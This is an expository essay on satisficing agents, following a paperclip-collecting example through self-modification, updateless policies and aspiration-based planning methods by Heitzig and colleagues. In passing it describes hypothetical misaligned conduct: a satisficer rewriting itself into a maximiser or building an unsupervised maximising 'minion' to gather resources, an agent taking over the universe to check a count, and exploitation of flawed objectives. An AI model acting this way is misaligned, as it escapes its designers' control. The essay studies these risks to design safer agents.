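The reply is right that Sally would also accept rewriting herself. When W is at least t, she is indifferent between staying as she is and becoming a maximiser, so her tie rule determines which she does. *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes two weaknesses of satisficers. They aren't reflectively stable, because they can design a successor that isn't a satisficer, and a tie is enough for Sally to do this. They aren't even reflectively consistent, because they sometimes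 prefer becoming a maximiser to staying as they are, though Sally has this preference only when she faces a loss.

This limits what anyone can achieve by removing the loss. Once changed, Sally ranks plans by min(E[u], 9), which gives her no positive reason to become a maximiser or build one. It gives her no reason to avoid doing so either, because a surplus of paperclips doesn't lower that value. A reader who had written about the problem in 2009 thought the real danger was that a satisficer would often find it simple and effective to build a maximising "minion" to gather resources, which might carry on unsupervised after the satisficer was satisfied.

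### Smaller changes that are enough

Any change that makes Sally take the 10 after a win is as good, by her own standard, as becoming a maximiser.

Sally could commit herself in advance on that one choice and change nothing else, either by paying the host or by arranging a small penalty for accepting the 9. Or she could change only her tie rule, so that when several options are good enough she takes the one her plan needs. This gets her to 9 without changing her preferences. She also owes nothing to the host who charges maximisers 0.6, as long as he charges only actual maximisers. The reader whose question prompted BruceyB's example was therefore nearly right. Sally can do what a maximiser would do in this game without becoming one, but she needs a tie rule that makes her do it.

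She could also avoid finding out whether she has won. Suppose she has to name a prize after the toss, and can ask to hear the result first. If she doesn't ask, the two prizes still correspond to plans worth 8.5 and 9, so she names the 10-paperclip prize. If she asks and has won, both prizes pass the threshold and she may name the 9-paperclip prize. Under the adverse tie rule, she ends up with half a paperclip less on average if she asks. *not all non maximisers become maximisers* notes that information can't hurt an agent that can modify itself before receiving it, because the agent can turn itself into one that ignores the information. An agent that can't modify itself may prefer not to know, depending among other things on how it breaks ties.

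Raising her threshold is less reliable. With a threshold of 9.5, Sally would reject the 9 after a win and take the 10. But if the prizes for winning were 9.6 and 11, both would meet the threshold, and under the adverse rule she would take the 9.6. The game would then be worth 8.8, less than the 9 she originally wanted. If she raises her threshold above anything she could get, she always uses the fallback rule, which is another way of becoming a maximiser.

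The penalty for taking the 9 affects only one prize in one game. If Sally became a maximiser, she would also hold out for the largest prize in every later game, even where she would otherwise have been content with less. Her loss gives her a reason to change something, but not a reason to prefer the largest change.

### Choosing a whole policy once

Some of Armstrong's readers suggested a satisficer that runs on updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies what it will do in response to anything it might learn. It judges policies by what it knew at the start, even after it learns more. In Sally's game, only the policy of refusing the 9 is good enough, so an updateless Sally takes the 10 after a win and doesn't need to rewrite herself.

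Armstrong calls such an agent "timeless" and concludes that it would still behave as a maximiser in many situations. A commenter replied that the timeless agent stays closer to the original satisficer than a maximiser does, because the original tie-breaking rule still applies whenever several strategies are above the threshold.

We can check the commenter's point by adding a prize. If a win lets Sally choose 9, 10 or 12, the three policies are worth 8.5, 9 and 10. An updateless satisficer rules out choosing 9 but may choose either 10 or 12, while a maximiser has to choose 12. The two must behave alike only if the best policy is the only one good enough, or if none is good enough and the fallback rule applies. In the original game, the best plan is worth exactly 9, so no other plan is good enough. BruceyB's example therefore can't show that updateless satisficers generally act like maximisers.

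An updateless satisficer, like a resolute one, can still make a choice that looks foolish later, because neither re-evaluates a policy once it has adopted it. If heads pays 20 and tails offers a choice between 9 and 0, the agent may adopt the policy of taking the 0 and will then take it if the coin lands tails.

Armstrong adds that a timeless satisficer with limited reasoning power might become a maximiser as a precaution, in case it can't work out all the right strategies beforehand. In Sally's game, a maximiser can wait until it sees the prizes and take the largest. But Sally doesn't need a complete policy either. Before the toss, she can work out that she needs an average of at least 10 from a win, then remember that number and compare the prizes with it when she sees them.

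### Carrying the target forward

The AI butler that shops for apples already worked this way, resetting its target when it reached the market. The general procedure comes from a group that includes Jobst Heitzig. Dima and colleagues, including Heitzig, develop it for several quantities at once. For a single quantity and an exact target, the procedure works as follows.

1. Before doing anything, the agent works backward through the tree and finds the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each point and by each action.
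2. At a choice point, it gives each action a target of its own. This is the current target if the action's range includes it, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
3. It picks an under-achieving action, whose target is at most the current one, and an over-achieving action, whose target is at least the current one. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the current target. If an action's target already equals the current one, that action will do by itself.
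4. After a chance event, it puts the target at the same relative position in the new range. A target that was a quarter of the way from the lowest reachable total to the highest is still a quarter of the way up afterward.

In Sally's game, the reachable expected totals range from 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is at the top of the range. If she wins, the range becomes 9 to 10, so her new target is 10 and she refuses the 9. If she loses, she gets 8 and has nothing to choose.

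If she aims for 8.75, she starts halfway up the range, so her target after a win is 9.5. Neither prize is worth that, so she tosses a coin to choose between the under-achieving option, 9, and the over-achieving one, 10. She then gets 9.5 on average if she wins and 8 if she loses, so her overall average is 8.75.

Rescaling matters more when there are choices on both sides of a chance event. Suppose an agent can choose 12 or 20 if a fair coin lands heads, and 0 or 4 if it lands tails. A sophisticated satisficer with a fixed threshold of 9 may take the 12 after heads. After tails no option reaches 9, so it takes the 4, and its expected value is 8. An agent that rescales its target starts with a range from ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6 to ½ × 20 + ½ × 4 = 12. Its target of 9 is halfway up that range, so it aims for the halfway point on each side, which is 16 after heads and 2 after tails. These two targets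 average 9.

### Why the target is met

The agent's expected total is guaranteed to equal its target if the target lies within the range the agent can reach from the start and the agent has the right probabilities. Dima and colleagues prove a version of this for finite decision problems in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

The proof depends on the rescaling being linear. Suppose an action leads to several branches, and branch i has probability pᵢ, a lowest reachable total Lᵢ and a highest reachable total Hᵢ. The action's lowest total L is the probability-weighted average of the Lᵢ, because the agent can behave in the lowest-scoring way on every branch. Likewise, its highest total H is the probability-weighted average of the Hᵢ.

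If the action's target is a fraction λ of the way up its range, the target is L + λ(H − L). On branch i the agent aims for Lᵢ + λ(Hᵢ − Lᵢ). The average of these new targets is

Σ pᵢ[Lᵢ + λ(Hᵢ − Lᵢ)] = L + λ(H − L),

which is the target it had before the chance event. A bad branch gets a low target and a good branch a high one, and the two differences cancel.

The rest follows by backward induction. At a final outcome, the lowest and highest totals are the same, so the target has to equal what the agent gets. At a chance point, the equation above implies that if the agent meets its target on every branch, it meets the target it had before. At a choice point, step 3 picks probabilities that keep the average equal to the current target. The agent therefore meets its target at every point, including the start.

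The agent has to calculate the top of each range by working out what a maximiser would achieve from there, and the bottom by working out what an agent trying to get as little as possible would achieve. It doesn't have to follow the maximiser's plan.

To calculate one step at a time, the agent also has to remember its current target, because what it will accept depends on that target as well as on the options available. But Dima and colleagues point out that for any policy that uses memory, some policy without memory has the same expected total.

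For example, the butler always reaches the market if it walks, but only two times out of three if it takes public transport. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose it aims for 3.5 apples and tosses a coin to decide how to travel. If it walks, its target at the market is still 3.5, so it buys six apples one time in six. If it takes public transport, its target there is 5.25, so it buys six apples three times in four. A butler that forgot how it had travelled and bought six apples on 40% of its visits would also bring home 3.5 apples on average, because it would reach the market five times in six and buy an average of 4.2 apples per visit (⅚ × 4.2 = 3.5). But someone would have to calculate the 40% beforehand from all the ways of reaching the market, whereas a butler that remembers how it travelled can work out each choice when it faces it.

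### Exactly 9 or at least 9

A threshold satisficer wants an expected total of at least t, but an agent following the procedure above aims for exactly t. This makes no difference in Sally's original game, because she can't expect more than 9. The difference is large in the tree with 12 or 20 paperclips after heads and 0 or 4 after tails. After tails, the agent aims for 2, so it tosses a coin between 4 paperclips and none, whereas a threshold satisficer would take the 4.

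When even the lowest reachable total exceeds the target, the agent has to aim for that total to stay as close to the target as it can. If heads pays 20 and tails offers a choice of 9 or 0, the reachable totals range from 10 to 14.5. With a target of 9, the agent would aim for 10, so it would have to take the 0 on tails.

An exact value, or a range with an upper limit, is desirable because more isn't always better. SatisfIA, a research project led by Heitzig, gives the example of an AI system that manages the climate and must keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. The project distinguishes its approach from satisficing, in which an agent generally prefers more of something but stops pursuing it once it has enough. It rejects satisficing because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. On this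 view, even partially maximising a flawed objective encourages an agent to exploit the flaws.

Aiming for an expected total of exactly nine paperclips differs from wanting exactly nine paperclips. One of Armstrong's readers proposed penalising the agent for every paperclip above nine, so that it would not want to become a maximiser. The reply was that this agent is already a maximiser, because its utility is highest when there are exactly nine paperclips, and it might take over the universe to build ever better ways of checking the count. An agent that wants an expected total of nine has no such motive, because a 90% chance of ten paperclips already meets its target.

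Sally can avoid the loss by carrying forward a minimum instead of an exact target, which keeps the useful part of the method. Her objective has no flaws, since she wants paperclips and the prizes are paperclips. The rule below follows from the definitions used here.

- She starts with a minimum of t, or of V* if no plan reaches t.
- At a choice point, she accepts any action whose highest reachable total is at least her current minimum. If an action's lowest reachable total is above that minimum, she raises the minimum to match when she takes it.
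- After a chance event, she rescales the minimum as before. If the result is below t, she raises it to t, or to the highest total still reachable if that is less.

Sally's expected total never falls below her current minimum. The proof is the same as before, with "at least" in place of "equal to". If she gets at least the minimum on each branch, her expected total is at least the average of those minimums. Raising the minimum on a branch to a level she can still reach increases that average. Because her minimum is never below t when t is within reach, she makes no loss by her own standard, at the start or later.

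The last part of the rule is her old threshold test, which prevents her from taking the 0. After tails, her carried minimum is 0, but she can still reach 9, so she raises the minimum to 9 and takes the 9. The test also helps when a preliminary toss pays 20 on tails and leads to her usual game on heads. In that case, a plan-favouring tie rule can leave her half a paperclip short after heads. If she carries a minimum instead, it is 8.5 after heads, and she raises it to 9 because she can still reach 9. After a win, the minimum becomes 10.

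The table shows the lowest expected total each version of Sally might get from the choices its rules allow. The target is 9 throughout, and losing yields 8 in the first two games.

| What Sally changes | A win offers 9 or 10 | A win offers 9, 10 or 12 | Heads pays 20, tails offers 9 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| Becomes a maximiser | 9 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Breaks ties in favour of a good enough plan | 9 | 9 | 14.5 |
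| Chooses a policy once | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Carries an exact target forward | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Carries a minimum forward and keeps the old test | 9 | 9 | 14.5 |

In the middle game, becoming a maximiser makes Sally take the 12. The other four changes also avoid the loss but let her settle for the 10, so she is still a satisficer in the sense that she doesn't insist on the most she can get.

If Sally carries a minimum forward, she lets a losing branch she can no longer reach affect her choice, as a resolute agent does. The plan-favouring tie rule also does this, but it leaves her indifferent between the prizes. With a minimum of 10, she now considers the 9 not good enough, so her standard itself depends on her past.

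### An upper limit as well

*not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes a "doubly-bounded satisficer", an agent that wants its expected utility to lie between a lower and an upper bound. In general it won't turn itself into a maximiser, which might overshoot the upper bound, or into a minimiser, which might fall below the lower one.

If Sally wanted between 8.6 and 8.9 paperclips, becoming a maximiser would give her too many (9), and always taking the 9 after a win would give her too few (8.5). She could instead toss a coin to choose between the prizes and expect 8.75. The post presents its agent as an oddity with no direct use. It doesn't rule out every form of maximising, since the agent could still rewrite itself to maximise some other function that is highest when the expected utility is within the bounds.

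Dima and colleagues give an agent of this general kind a way to plan. Their agent has a set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration set, which changes as the agent moves through the tree. When the totals measure a single quantity, the set is an interval. For example, Sally's interval might run from 8.6 to 9, the highest expected total she can reach.

- The middle of this interval, 8.8, is 60% of the way from 8.5 to 9. After a win, the agent puts the new middle 60% of the way from 9 to 10, at 9.6.
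- The interval keeps its width of 0.4 if there is room for it, so it now runs from 9.4 to 9.8. On a branch with less room, the agent shrinks it to fit.
- Sally picks a prize by any method she likes, then mixes in just enough of the other to stay within the interval. If she picks the 10, she takes it 80% of the time. If she picks the 9, she takes it 60% of the time.

After a loss Sally has only the 8, so her overall expected total is between 8.7 and 8.9, inside the original interval. But she can no longer take the 10 every time, though a threshold satisficer with a target of 8.6 could. Dima and colleagues note that an agent that starts out wanting "at least" some amount can later acquire an upper limit, and then avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would. The limit serves no purpose for Sally, but it is what makes the method attractive to someone who worries about what an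 AI system might do to get the last bit of reward.

### Several quantities at once

A goal can also involve more than one total. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent's expected totals have to fall within the set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and money.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that an agent with several thresholds reduces to one with a single threshold. If the agent wants E[U₁] above N₁ and E[U₂] above N₂, it could define U₃ as the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂, and want E[U₃] above 0. But this is a stricter demand. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent either ten apples or ten pears, and it wants an expected total of more than four of each. It expects five of each, so it meets both thresholds. But whichever way the coin lands, it has none of one fruit,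 so U₃ is always −4. Taking the smaller value in each outcome and then averaging is different from averaging each fruit separately, much as capping each outcome is different from capping the average.

With one quantity, the agent measures its position between the results of the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring policies. With two, it uses three reference policies whose expected results form a triangle, and any point inside the triangle is a weighted average of the corners. After a chance event changes the expected results, the agent applies the old weights to the new corners. This is the same linear rescaling, so the average of the new targets again equals the old target.

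A whole set is harder to carry forward than a point because, if the agent rescaled every point this way, some combinations of the results could average to something outside the original set. So the agent rescales only the set's centre, moves an unstretched copy of the set to the rescaled centre, and shrinks the copy if necessary. When the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, the averages stay inside the original set.

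The method needs this condition. *not all non maximisers become maximisers* notes that a mix of acceptable policies may be unacceptable if the agent's acceptable range has a gap. If Sally would accept an expected value of 8.5 or 9 but nothing in between, she could commit to either prize but could not toss a coin to decide between them, because the toss's expected value would fall in the gap.

The agent usually has several ways to stay within its set, and Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom for safety. It could prefer actions close to what a person would do by default. It could also avoid states where it could make the future very unpredictable, whether by malfunction or on purpose. They recommend letting such criteria influence a partly random choice rather than maximising them, since a flawed safety measure can be exploited like any other objective. Sally doesn't have this freedom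 in her original game, because her target of 9 is the most she can reach and only one plan reaches it.

Tests of the method have been modest. To find suitable reference policies, Dima and colleagues search in different directions until the policies they have found surround the target. They have no proof of how long this takes, but in experiments on randomly generated trees with two actions at each choice point, the number of searches seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities. The procedure also assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities, as Sally does. An agent that didn't could try to learn the ranges from experience, and the group's preliminary experiments suggest that this is viable for a single quantity.
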